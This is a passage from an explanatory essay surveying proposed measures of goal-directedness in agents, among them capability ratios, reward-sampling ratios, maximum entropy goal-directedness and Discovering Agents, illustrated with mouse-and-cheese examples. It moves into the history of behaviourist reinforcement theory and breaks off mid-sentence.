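Kosoy interprets the score as roughly how many of the bits in a policy's description contribute to its agency. She conjectures that randomly generated policies will rarely score highly, even though their descriptions are long. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general and the formula searches over every computable utility function. The score also depends on the language used to measure complexity. Changing the language shifts the score by at most a constant, but that constant could easily exceed the 2 bits that a mouse in a corridor scores.

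### Dividing by what the agent could have achieved

A low score on any of these measures could mean that the agent lacks ability or that it does not use the ability it has. Everitt and colleagues argue that research on AI has often equated goal-directedness with performance and so mixed up the two. Their measure is a ratio:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[U]}{\max_{\pi^* \in \Pi_c}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[U]}$$

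The numerator is the basic drive, with a baseline π₀ that picks actions uniformly at random. The set Π_c contains the policies within the agent's capabilities, so the denominator is the drive the agent would have if it used those capabilities fully.

A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time has a ratio of 0.6 if its nose is always right, and 1 if its nose is right only 80% of the time. These ratios are the same whether the observer scores a miss as 0 or as −1, because the change multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same amount. A ratio of 0 means the agent does no better than chance, and a negative ratio means it does worse. A ratio above 1 means the observer has underestimated the agent's capabilities.

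Those capabilities are hard to measure. Everitt and colleagues measure them in language models that stack blocks by testing each ability in a separate subtask, then simulating how well a model would do if it used them all. An experimenter could test the mouse's nose in a small box with a scented pot and an unscented one. If the mouse picks the scented pot 95% of the time, the experimenter can assume it could reach the cheese with probability 0.95, and the ratio is 0.3 / 0.45, or about 0.67. But if the mouse gets as distracted in the box as in the corridor, it will pick the right pot only 80% of the time and its ratio will be 1. The method can therefore detect an ability the agent isn't using in the main task only if the agent uses it in a subtask.

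The ratio is also unreliable for agents with little ability. If the mouse's nose is right 52% of the time, the denominator is only 0.02. A mouse that always follows this nose might by chance succeed in 53% of the recorded trials, which would give a ratio of 1.5. For a mouse with no sense of smell, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the ratio is undefined.

### Generating policies from random goals

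Xu and Rivera's measure does not require the observer to choose a goal. It compares how likely the agent's policy is under different ways of generating policies:

- Uniform policy sampling picks a policy at random from all possible policies.
- Uniform reward sampling gives every state, or every move between states, a random reward, then finds a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for those rewards.
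- Uniform sparsity sampling does the same but gives rewards to only some of the states or moves, which should favour policies that look further ahead.

In its simplest form, the measure is

$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{uniform reward sampling})}{P(\pi \mid \text{uniform policy sampling})}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the policy is more likely to come from optimising some reward than from choosing actions at random. Other versions put sparse rewards in the numerator, and one of these compares them with ordinary random rewards instead of random policies. Sparse rewards stand in for simple goals, which makes it harder to explain a policy by a convoluted reward function.

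A policy's score depends on which outcomes the observer assigns rewards to. In the mouse example, suppose the observer describes the end of a trial only as "cheese" or "no cheese", and gives each a random reward. The best policy is to follow the smell when cheese has the higher reward, which happens half the time, and to go against it otherwise. Each of these policies has probability 1/2 under reward sampling and 1/4 under policy sampling, so each scores 2. Always turning left and always turning right both score 0.

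If the observer instead describes the end of a trial as "left end" or "right end", the scores reverse, so always turning left scores 2 and following the smell scores 0. If the observer gives a separate random reward to each turn in each situation, all four policies are equally likely to be optimal, and each scores 1.

Larger problems have too many policies to list, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict which method produced a given policy, using equal numbers of policies from both methods. If the classifier assigns probability p to reward sampling, the estimate of G is p / (1 − p). For the mouse that follows the smell, with rewards for "cheese" and "no cheese", a perfect classifier would assign a probability of 2/3, which recovers the score of 2.

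They tested this on 10,000 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states and four actions, in which the agent could always choose to stay where it was. They computed an optimal policy for half of the problems and assigned random policies to the other half. The most useful feature for telling the two kinds of policy apart was whether the agent stayed in place forever, followed by how many other states it could reach directly from the states it visited. Policies that left the agent more options were more likely to have come from optimising a reward. A small neural network did not classify the policies significantly better than a simple statistical model.

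The classifiers failed to distinguish policies optimised for sparse rewards from those optimised for ordinary random rewards. In problems where actions led to random states with random probabilities, 10,000 sampled reward functions produced almost as many different optimal policies, and no policy came up more than three times. Optimal policies there looked much like random ones, and making the rewards sparser did not help. The measure therefore works only in environments with enough structure for optimal policies to have something in common.

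Xu and Rivera also ran tests on a simulated taxi and on the language model Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned copies of the language model on maths problems. Some copies received feedback on one random token (a word or part of a word) in each text, and others on every token. A classifier trained on the copies' internal activity could tell the two kinds apart among models fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems. It also placed models that had received feedback on ten tokens between the two kinds.

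This is weak evidence about goals, because the classifier used the models' internal activity instead of their behaviour and may have learned to recognise a training method. Xu and Rivera call the evidence preliminary and acknowledge that they have no agreed standard of goal-directedness to check their results against.

### Shimi's set of statistics

Shimi proposed describing a system by several numbers for each candidate goal. He defined a goal as a set of states to reach in each environment, and excluded goals that merely restate what the system does. One number is the goal's complexity. Another, generalisation, is how often the system reaches the goal across environments and starting points, with a deduction for goals that random behaviour would reach quickly. Efficiency compares the system's speed with the fastest possible, so a mouse that takes 20 steps to reach cheese 10 steps away would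 score 0.5. Explainability is how closely the system's actions match those of a policy trained to pursue the goal. The observer can compare that policy's predictions with those of a simple model that does not mention goals.

A commenter objected that the formulas were arbitrary. For example, adding a constant to the value of every action changed the explainability score without changing the preferences between actions. The commenter argued more broadly that if several different formulas fit an intuition equally well, nobody has understood the intuition well enough to measure it. Shimi came to agree, and tried to find requirements that only one formula could meet.

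### Luck, incompetence, easy goals and baselines

The table below applies four of the measures to five mice. It uses a scale of 0 and 1 for the drive, the four deterministic policies for the count in bits, and rewards for "cheese" and "no cheese" for Xu and Rivera's ratio. The last column has a gap because the exact form of that ratio covers only deterministic policies. Xu and Rivera deal with imperfect agents by also sampling nearly optimal policies.

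| Mouse | Drive | Bits | Capability ratio | Xu and Rivera's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect nose, always follows it | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Perfect nose, goes the wrong way a fifth of the time | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | – |
| Nose right 80% of the time, always follows it | 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Perfect nose, always turns left | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect nose, always avoids the cheese | −0.5 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

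Xu and Rivera's ratio is the same for a mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that avoids it, because each is optimal for some reward. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, MacDermott and colleagues' measure of how well a goal predicts behaviour, also gives both mice the same score.

Luck affects optimisation power most directly, because optimisation power scores the result of a particular case. A mouse that turns at random and finds the cheese three times running has reached the best of eight equally likely results, which scores 3 bits. The probability of scoring k bits or more by chance is at most 2⁻ᵏ, so high scores are rarely luck. But a low score can be evidence that no optimiser was at work, as a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out. If any optimiser in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, a result scoring 10 bits suggests there was none.

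The other measures use expected results or whole policies, so luck affects only an observer's estimates of them, though that can still matter in small experiments. Over ten trials, a mouse that turns at random has about a 5% chance of finding the cheese eight or more times, which would put its estimated drive at 0.3 or higher.

Incompetence lowers the drive and can lower the count in bits, but it does not necessarily lower the capability ratio. However, the ratio is undefined (0/0) for a beginner who loses every game of chess to a grandmaster if no policy within the beginner's abilities could have won and random moves would also lose.

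Resources can also make up for a lack of intelligence. Another commenter imagined a village idiot who gains more optimisation power than Einstein by learning the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The capability ratio would instead compare what the idiot does with the money to what he could have done with it.

Counting results also ignores the effort behind them. One commenter described an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin does not land heads on its next flip. It can never score more than about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and builds a structure around the sun to power its checks that the coin is gone. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, measure effort instead of results. Their score for a living system is the base-ten logarithm of the ratio of the effort a random search takes to the effort the system's own search takes. An amoeba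 that reaches its target with a hundredth of the effort of wandering at random would score 2.

Suppose a mouse always picks a branch of a maze that contains cheese. If nine of the ten branches contain cheese, its drive is 0.1 and its score is 0.15 bits. If one branch in ten contains cheese, the drive is 0.9 and the score is 3.3 bits. With one branch in a thousand, the drive rises only to 0.999, but the score rises to 10 bits. Counting therefore separates hard goals from very hard ones better than drive does. The capability ratio is 1 in all three mazes, because the mouse always does as well as it can.

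All of these measures depend on the baseline, and a baseline that draws actions uniformly at random depends on how the observer lists the actions. Suppose the cheese is always at the left end of the corridor and a mouse that could always go left does so 80% of the time. If the observer lists the possible actions as "left" and "right", the drive is 0.3 and the capability ratio is 0.6. If the observer lists them as "walk left", "run left" and "go right", a random mouse goes left two-thirds of the time, and the same behaviour has a drive of only 0.13 and a ratio of 0.4.

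## Measures that ask how well a goal predicts behaviour

Instead of comparing results, researchers can assume that a system has a certain goal, predict its behaviour from that goal, and check how good the predictions are. This turns Dennett's intentional stance into a measurement. The proposals differ in what they compare the goal-based predictions with.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares describing a system as a device, by stating a rule that turns its inputs into outputs, with describing it as an agent, by stating a goal and working out what something with that goal would do. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. The neural network that suggests moves in AlphaGo is easier to describe by its goal of winning at Go than by its mechanism, which is a long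 list of apparently arbitrary numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a probability. They start by giving the two hypotheses equal probability, then use Bayes' rule to update on the behaviour:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent}) + P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{device})}$$

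The agent hypothesis averages over a list of possible goals and over how often the agent makes mistakes. The device hypothesis averages over many possible rules.

Suppose a mouse follows the smell of cheese in all ten trials, five with the cheese on each side. Under the agent hypothesis, the mouse is after cheese, and its rate of mistakes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The probability of ten correct turns is then 1/11. Under the device hypothesis, the mouse has a separate, unknown probability of turning left for each smell, and the probability of those turns is 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. The mouse is therefore an agent with probability 0.77. The agent hypothesis does better because it has one unknown number to fit instead of two.

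The result of this calculation depends on which goals the observer thinks of. For a mouse that turned left every time, the calculation gives a probability of 0.01. If the observer adds "reach the left end" to the list of goals and gives both goals equal weight, the probability rises to 0.62.

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. A device could choose its next move only from its last move and what was directly in front of it, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. The table gives the odds for some of the paths they tried.

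| Path | Better hypothesis | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The inefficient path is stronger evidence of a goal than the straight one, because the balloon it led to was much harder to reach. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the device hypothesis explained its path better than any fixed goal did, but the hypothesis of an agent that occasionally changed its goal explained it better still.

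The odds for the random path are misleading because the method only compares its two hypotheses with each other, and both predict this path poorly. Assuming that all four moves were equally likely at every step would have predicted the path better than either hypothesis did.

Biehl and Virgo, in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), check whether a system's physical workings are consistent with those of a rational agent, rather than comparing predictions. The system passes if its internal states change as beliefs should and its actions are the best ones given those beliefs and a goal. This test requires a model of the system's internal states, and an agent that acts irrationally would fail it.

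### Trying without succeeding

Shimi argued in *Focus* that a system can be goal-directed without being competent. AlphaGo consistently loses to its stronger successor AlphaZero, but it is still trying to win. He therefore proposed measuring a system's focus on a goal, meaning how hard it tries to achieve it.

To calculate focus, the observer defines a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. The observer then collects all the policies that reinforcement learning (training by reward) could produce from that reward, including the mediocre ones that appear partway through training. Focus is high if the system's policy is close to one of these policies, for example if the two choose the same action in most situations.

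It is hard to decide how much training to require. If none is required, any policy can be the starting point and so belongs to the collection, which means every system counts as perfectly focused on every goal. Shimi suggested that training should update the value of every state at least once. A commenter replied that a program that had visited every position in Go would already be extremely capable, so this requirement would make the measure depend on competence again.

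Broad goals cause another problem, because every policy is perfectly focused on the goal of being in any state at all. The same commenter did not want to say that a system busy fetching bananas was fully focused on "fetch me bananas or beat me at chess". Shimi proposed giving less weight to goals that are easy to satisfy, but he had no formula for this. He also came to doubt that reinforcement learning was the right way to generate the policies.

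### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues solve the problem of competence differently. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, uses a set of predictions that covers every level of success an agent could achieve. It compares the best of these with a uniform guess, which gives every action the same probability.

The observer first chooses a utility function and works out which expected utilities are attainable. If the utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, a mouse in the corridor can attain any expected utility from −1 to 1.

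For each attainable utility, the observer then finds the most random policy that achieves it. Randomness here means entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the actions are. The reason for choosing the most random policy is to assume nothing about the agent except how well it does. When there is a single decision, these policies have the form

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a, s]}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a', s]}}$$

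where s is the situation, a is an action, and the number β represents how rational the agent is. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the agent chooses the best action more and more reliably, and a negative β makes it favour the worst one.

The last step is to find the policy in this set that best predicts what the agent does. The observer scores each prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the agent's action, averages these scores, and subtracts the average score of a uniform guess:

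$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\Big]$$

Here n is the number of available actions. If the agent makes several decisions, the observer adds up the differences.

The best prediction for the mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 is the policy that does the same. This policy has β = log 2, using natural logarithms, since e^β / (e^β + e^−β) = 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. Its average score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, while a uniform guess scores log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable from the goal, so its goal-directedness is the maximum, 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

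The example also shows why the observer needs predictions for different levels of success. Someone who predicted that the first mouse would always go to the cheese would give its wrong turns a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single wrong turn would give that prediction the worst possible score.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the result as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. If the mouse finds the cheese in eight of ten trials, that record is about seven times as probable under the goal-based prediction as under a uniform guess. Larger problems allow higher scores because the agent has more chances to provide evidence. A mouse that chose correctly in ten successive corridors would score 6.9.

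An agent can be predictable and still score zero. A mouse that always turns left is completely predictable, but it goes to the cheese half the time, so assuming that it wants cheese does not help to predict its turns. The policy in the set that predicts them best is the uniform guess.

The score also depends on what the observer thinks the mouse knows. Suppose a mouse always follows its nose, but its nose is right only 80% of the time. The mouse scores 0.19 if the observer records where the cheese really is, but 0.69 if the observer records what the nose detects, because the mouse always makes the best choice given that information.

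### Scale, influence and intermediate goals

The units of the utility function do not affect the score, because doubling every utility halves the β that gives the best prediction and leaves the prediction unchanged. They would affect it if the observer fixed β at 1, as some methods of inverse reinforcement learning in effect do. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, doubling the utilities alone would then improve the average score of the prediction from −0.13 to −0.018.

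The score is zero for any outcome that the agent cannot influence. If the utility depends only on where the experimenter put the cheese before the trial, every policy has the same expected utility. The most random policy with that utility chooses actions uniformly, so no policy in the set predicts the agent's behaviour better than a uniform guess.

Mice that avoid cheese score as highly as mice that seek it because the set includes policies with negative β. MacDermott and colleagues think this suits their purpose, since neither behaviour is likely to be accidental.

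If the observer doesn't know the goal, they can search a class of utility functions for the one that scores highest. When the only outcomes are "cheese" and "no cheese", there are three cases to try: preferring cheese, preferring no cheese, and being indifferent. In larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust it in small steps. This search may miss the best function, so the score it finds is only a lower bound on the highest score.

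They also prove a theorem about intermediate goals. Suppose a mouse makes two moves and then either gets the cheese or does not. An observer who knows where the mouse and the cheese are after the second move can learn nothing more from the earlier decisions about whether the mouse gets the cheese. By this theorem, the mouse must be at least as goal-directed towards those final positions as it is towards getting the cheese, if the observer allows any utility function over each.

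The proof converts a utility function over the later outcome T into one over the intermediate outcome S:

$$U_S(s) = \sum_t P(t \mid s)\, U_T(t)$$

Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so any prediction based on the later goal can also be derived from an intermediate goal. Searching a larger set of predictions cannot lower the score.

This is useful because observers can find evidence of a goal without waiting for the distant future. An agent that is goal-directed towards something next week must also be goal-directed towards something tomorrow. But it also means that observers cannot tell from a high score whether an agent values an outcome for its own sake or as a means to something later.

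The intermediate outcome has to include everything that matters to the goal. The mouse's position alone is not enough, because the left end has cheese on some trials and not on others. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting cheese but zero for the goal of being at a particular end.

### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto a cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than it intended. The agent receives a reward of +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

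In one experiment, a policy took random actions between 10% and 90% of the time. The score for the true reward was 2.4 at 10%, 0.5 at 40%, and below 0.01 from 70% upwards. With a search for the best-fitting utility function instead, the score fell from 26.1 to about 0.1.

The other experiment made the goal easier by enlarging it from one square to four. The agent followed an optimal policy each time.

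| Number of goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score for the best-fitting utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward falls by about half as the goal gets easier, although it rises slightly between three squares and four. Doing well is weaker evidence of trying when many policies would do well. The scores in the last column stay high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour fits a narrower goal that includes only those squares. Fewer policies do well on that narrower goal. An observer who trusted the highest score would therefore credit the agent with a narrower goal than the one it was optimising.

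Together, the two experiments show that a mostly competent agent can score poorly if it makes the wrong kind of mistakes, a weakness that MacDermott and colleagues do not discuss. With one goal square, the optimal policy scored 37.8 for the true reward, but a policy that was random only a tenth of the time scored 2.4. A likely reason is that the predictions treat mistakes that lose a lot of reward as rarer than mistakes that lose little. An agent that occasionally moves at random is just as likely to do so beside the cliff as elsewhere, so its mistakes do not fit this pattern.

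These experiments used a very small world and policies whose goals the researchers already knew. They show how the measure behaves, but not whether it would find an unknown goal in a complicated system. Calculating the measure also requires running other policies in the environment, so a record of past behaviour is not enough.

### Rajcic and Søgaard's objections

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the measure gives strange results when a goal is out of reach. If a mouse is in a maze with no cheese, every policy is equally good at obtaining cheese, so the measure can't distinguish searching for it from wandering at random. MacDermott and colleagues' theorem gives a score of zero here. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score possible in that maze, so the score means that all behaviours are equally goal-directed, not that the mouse has no goal.

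They make a similar point about a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it turns. They say the answer depends on how the observer describes the situation. If the utility depends only on whether the mouse falls in, the score is zero. If it also depends on how soon the mouse falls in, the direction it turns might matter.

MacDermott and colleagues have a reasonable answer, because they treat the score as a measure of evidence and say that a lack of evidence does not imply a lack of goal-directedness. A score of zero in a maze without cheese means that the maze was a bad test, and the observer can put the mouse in a maze with cheese instead. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that Everitt and colleagues' comparison with an agent's capabilities might also help, but that comparison is a ratio, and it becomes zero divided by zero when no policy makes any difference.

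Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. They ask whether the mouse wants to eat the cheese now or only to claim it for later, and whether legal ownership would satisfy the mouse. They see no general way to tell whether an agent cares about such a condition, and an observer can always add another one to the goal.

The measure can settle some of these cases. Suppose a mouse always goes to the cheese, which is cheddar on half the trials and brie on the rest. A utility function that rewards any cheese predicts every turn and scores 0.69. One that rewards only cheddar scores 0.35 because it predicts nothing on the brie trials, so the broader goal is the better explanation.

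But if every piece of cheese also relieves the mouse's hunger, the goals of getting cheese and relieving hunger predict the same behaviour, so they get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses. With a flexible enough set of utility functions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs. They therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would not be very informative. To avoid this problem, observers can leave the system's own actions out of the candidate goals or penalise complicated utility functions. Neither rule shows whether the mouse's goal is to get cheese or to relieve hunger, which requires an experiment where one can happen without the other.

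Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the measure assumes a single agent in an environment that does not respond to it strategically. They imagine two mice competing for a piece of cheese. If one sees the other walking away from the cheese, it has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best policy depends on the other's, and the game-theoretic calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

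An observer could score each mouse by holding the other mouse's policy fixed and treating that other mouse as part of the environment, but the scores may no longer be right once the mice start responding to each other. MacDermott and colleagues list the amount of computation needed as a limitation even for a single agent.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside the system would avoid these problems. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that networks can achieve the same goal in too many ways for a classifier to recognise it. However, internal evidence other than raw weights might still work, and they accept that their choice of classifier may have affected the result.

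They think goal-directedness is not objective because a score only describes how well a formal model fits a system. They would rather observe how agents behave in realistic simulations, without first deciding what the agents' goals are. But they accept that the existing measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

Supporters of these measures already accept much of this. Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative and their probabilities subjective. But relative scores can still support testable predictions. If "any cheese" scores higher than "cheddar" as the mouse's goal, the mouse should keep following the smell in a corridor that contains only brie, and if it stops, the observer chose the wrong goal.

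### Testing whether behaviour would adapt

MacDermott and colleagues' score describes how well a goal predicts behaviour in the circumstances where the observer measured it. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores, because that move may take them to different parts of the environment. A goal that predicts behaviour well in one place may also fail to predict it in another.

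In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They give the example of a rock that is the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. They argue that Orseau and colleagues' method could classify such a rock as an agent because the method considers only what a system actually does. They also think the method has little basis for identifying agents when only a few behaviours are possible, since even a purely mechanical description is then very short.

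Their main example is a mouse between two squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the other way. A mouse that tries to go right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

The experimenter now usually puts the cheese on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse wants the cheese, it will start heading left. The experimenter could also make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides in the opposite direction to the one it chose. A mouse that wants the cheese should then set off away from it.

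A further change can distinguish ends from means. Suppose the experimenter arranges for the mouse to get cheese equally often wherever it ends up. A mouse that cared about its position for its own sake would still adjust to changes in the ice, so if it stops adjusting, its position was only a means of getting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues' theorem shows that predictive scores cannot always settle this question, so here the intervention provides information that the score lacks.

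Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into an algorithm that identifies a system's decisions and goals from experiments. They prove that the algorithm is correct under several assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally and that the experimenter can change every relevant part of the environment. Real animals and AI systems will rarely meet these conditions.

On this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Likewise, a policy from reinforcement learning usually stops adapting when training ends, so Kenton and colleagues apply the term "agent" to the training process. They regard this as an insight, because simple systems often get much of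 their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This focus on the creating process makes the definition less suitable for assessing the finished system alone.

The method can handle some systems with several agents. In one common design for reinforcement learning, a critic estimates the reward for each action and an actor uses those estimates to choose actions. The critic adapts if the effects of actions on the world change, while the actor adapts only to the critic, so the algorithm identifies two agents with different goals. If the observer leaves out the critic, the algorithm identifies a single agent whose goal is reward. Kenton and colleagues accept that the answer depends on which variables the observer includes, much as Abel and colleagues argue about agency in general. The algorithm also makes mistakes when its assumptions fail, such as treating a human and a robot that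 share a goal as one agent.

MacDermott and colleagues object that the method requires the observer to label some variables as mechanisms (the rules by which other variables behave) without defining what makes something a mechanism. The same mouse can count as an agent or not, depending on the labels. In a comment on Kenton's 2022 post *Discovering Agents*, Ryan Carey raised the related problem that the observer must know what counts as a physical system's policy before applying the method to it. The method also gives only a yes-or-no answer, whereas maximum entropy goal-directedness comes in degrees.

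MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by calculating their score across deliberately changed environments, which they leave to future work. The icy floor example shows how this could help distinguish a mouse that adapts to where the cheese usually is from one that heads right out of habit. When the cheese is usually on the right, both mice head right and score 0.69. When it is usually on the left, the habitual mouse still scores 0.69, because it now looks like a perfect cheese-avoider. But if the observer must use the same utility function and value of β to predict behaviour in both environments, the adaptive mouse scores 0.69 and the habitual mouse scores zero.

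## How reinforcement and punishment fit the definition

A drive describes a system's current policy, whereas reinforcement and punishment describe how the policy changes. A consequence reinforces a behaviour if it makes that behaviour more likely relative to its alternatives, and punishes the behaviour if it makes it less likely. These definitions also rest on a comparison, between the policy the system has after the consequence and the policy it would have had without it.

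### The law of effect

Edward Thorndike's *Animal Intelligence* (1911) contains the classic statement of the idea, which he called the law of effect. An animal can respond to the same situation in several ways. Other things being equal, a response that brings satisfaction immediately or soon afterwards becomes more firmly connected with the situation and more likely when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection. Delay matters a great deal. Thorndike imagined four boxes whose doors open 1, 5, 50 and 500 seconds after a cat turns a button. The cat would be quickest to learn a prompt escape from the 1-second box, and would almost certainly never learn one from the 500-second box.

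Thorndike defined a satisfying state by behaviour, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or preserve. This is close to saying that the animal already has a drive, in the comparative sense, towards that state. The state need not be good for the animal. Thorndike's examples of powerful satisfiers in humans include overeating and alcohol.

B. F. Skinner removed satisfaction from the definition. In *Science and Human Behavior* (Skinner, 1953), the only defining feature of a reinforcing stimulus is that it reinforces. To test whether an event is reinforcing, an experimenter records how often an animal makes some response, arranges for the event to follow that response, and looks for a change. The frequency might have changed anyway, so Skinner recommended alternately supplying and withholding the event to see whether the frequency changes with it.

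Skinner called a stimulus a positive reinforcer if presenting it makes behaviour more likely, as food does, and a negative reinforcer if removing it does, as with a loud noise. He defined punishment as the reverse procedure, presenting a negative reinforcer or removing a positive one. Colombo dos Santos and Carvalho Neto contrast this with functional definitions, which also require the behaviour to become less likely. Suppose a rat presses a lever to turn off a noise, but runs in its wheel as much as before even when running turns the noise on. The noise is punishment for running under Skinner's definition, but not under a functional definition like the one at the start of this section.

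### The charge of circularity

If a reinforcer is whatever strengthens behaviour, the law of effect seems to mean only that whatever strengthens behaviour strengthens it. Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, imagined a critic restating the law as "The animal does what it does because it does it". He thought this was probably not entirely fair. But experimenters can usually tell whether something satisfies an animal only by seeing whether the animal learns from it, and Postman argued that they cannot then cite the satisfaction as the cause of the learning.

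Skinner saw nothing circular in classifying events by their effects, but agreed that it would be circular to then say that an event strengthens a response *because* it is reinforcing.

Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, defended even that kind of explanation. He imagined a Martian scientist who knows nothing about needs or pleasures watching a rat in a T-shaped maze. The rat turns each way equally often at first, but after many runs it almost always turns right. Turning right twists the rat's body and brings it nearer to a green wall, the North Pole and a dynamo across the campus. It also takes the rat to a knotted wooden box and a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies all of these and finds that only the seeds affect which way the rat learns to turn.

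The Martian then finds that the seeds also strengthen lever-pressing, chain-pulling and marble-rolling, and predicts that they will strengthen any other response that rats can learn. Meehl called the general version of this claim the Weak Law of Effect: a stimulus that reinforces one learnable response will reinforce them all. His Strong Law adds that no response becomes stronger through learning without such a stimulus. Experiments could refute the Weak Law, so it is not true by definition. Meehl suggested an exception himself. Food reinforces many things that cats do, but he doubted that anyone could use it to train a famished cat to move a piece of liver across a room to a box, presumably because the cat would eat the liver first. He admitted that the Strong Law would be difficult to refute until someone specified amounts and times.

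On this account, "the rat learned because it was reinforced" means that the seeds belong to a class of things that strengthen behaviour in rats, and that, other things being equal, this rat would not have learned without them. Meehl compared this explanation, which is shallow but not empty, with saying that a door keeps closing because it has a spring on it.

Meehl's two claims have different uses. An experimenter can show that the seeds caused the learning in the maze by withholding them, even if they never reinforced anything else. Trying the seeds with levers and chains allows the experimenter to predict a reinforcer's effect. Thorndike's definition offers another way to predict reinforcers, by observing what the animal already seeks. David Premack later tested a related idea using the activities that animals freely choose.

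### Hull's internal drive

Clark Hull wanted to explain why some events reinforce behaviour and others do not. In *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries* (1949), he proposed that a need such as hunger is accompanied by an internal state, called drive, and produces characteristic signals from the body's receptors. If an animal responds to a stimulus at about the time those signals diminish, its tendency to respond to that stimulus in the same way grows.

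Drive also affects learned behaviour. In Hull's theory, the strength of a learned response is the product of habit strength, drive, the intensity of the stimulus, the size of the reward, and a factor that shrinks as the reward is delayed. Because these multiply, a rat with no drive will not press a lever, however strong its habit. Hull estimated that hunger drive peaks after about 59 hours without food, then declines as starvation weakens the animal.

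Judging reinforcement only by how often a behaviour occurs can be misleading. A rat that stops pressing a lever after a large meal has not lost the habit, and the last pellet did not punish it for pressing. The phrase "than it would otherwise have been" in the definition avoids this mistake, provided the observer compares the rat with one that is just as full.

Hull's theory also contains a comparative drive, though he did not call it one. His first postulate is that an animal's unlearned responses to a need are more likely to end that need than reactions picked at random from those it shows under other conditions.

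Meehl doubted that reinforcement could be defined as the reduction of an internal drive, because nobody could specify the inner events that all reinforcers share. For example, a rat will press a lever to turn off a light, but it is not obvious what need this meets. Meehl accepted that needs might cause behaviour, but pointed out that researchers infer needs from what animals do, so the behavioural definition has to come first.

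### Preference as log-odds

The learning algorithms used in AI make these ideas precise. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that reinforcement learning is essentially behaviourism, with states and actions in place of stimuli and responses. One difference is that we can calculate exactly how a reward changes an algorithm's policy.

The preference for action a over action b in situation s can be written as the logarithm of the odds between them:

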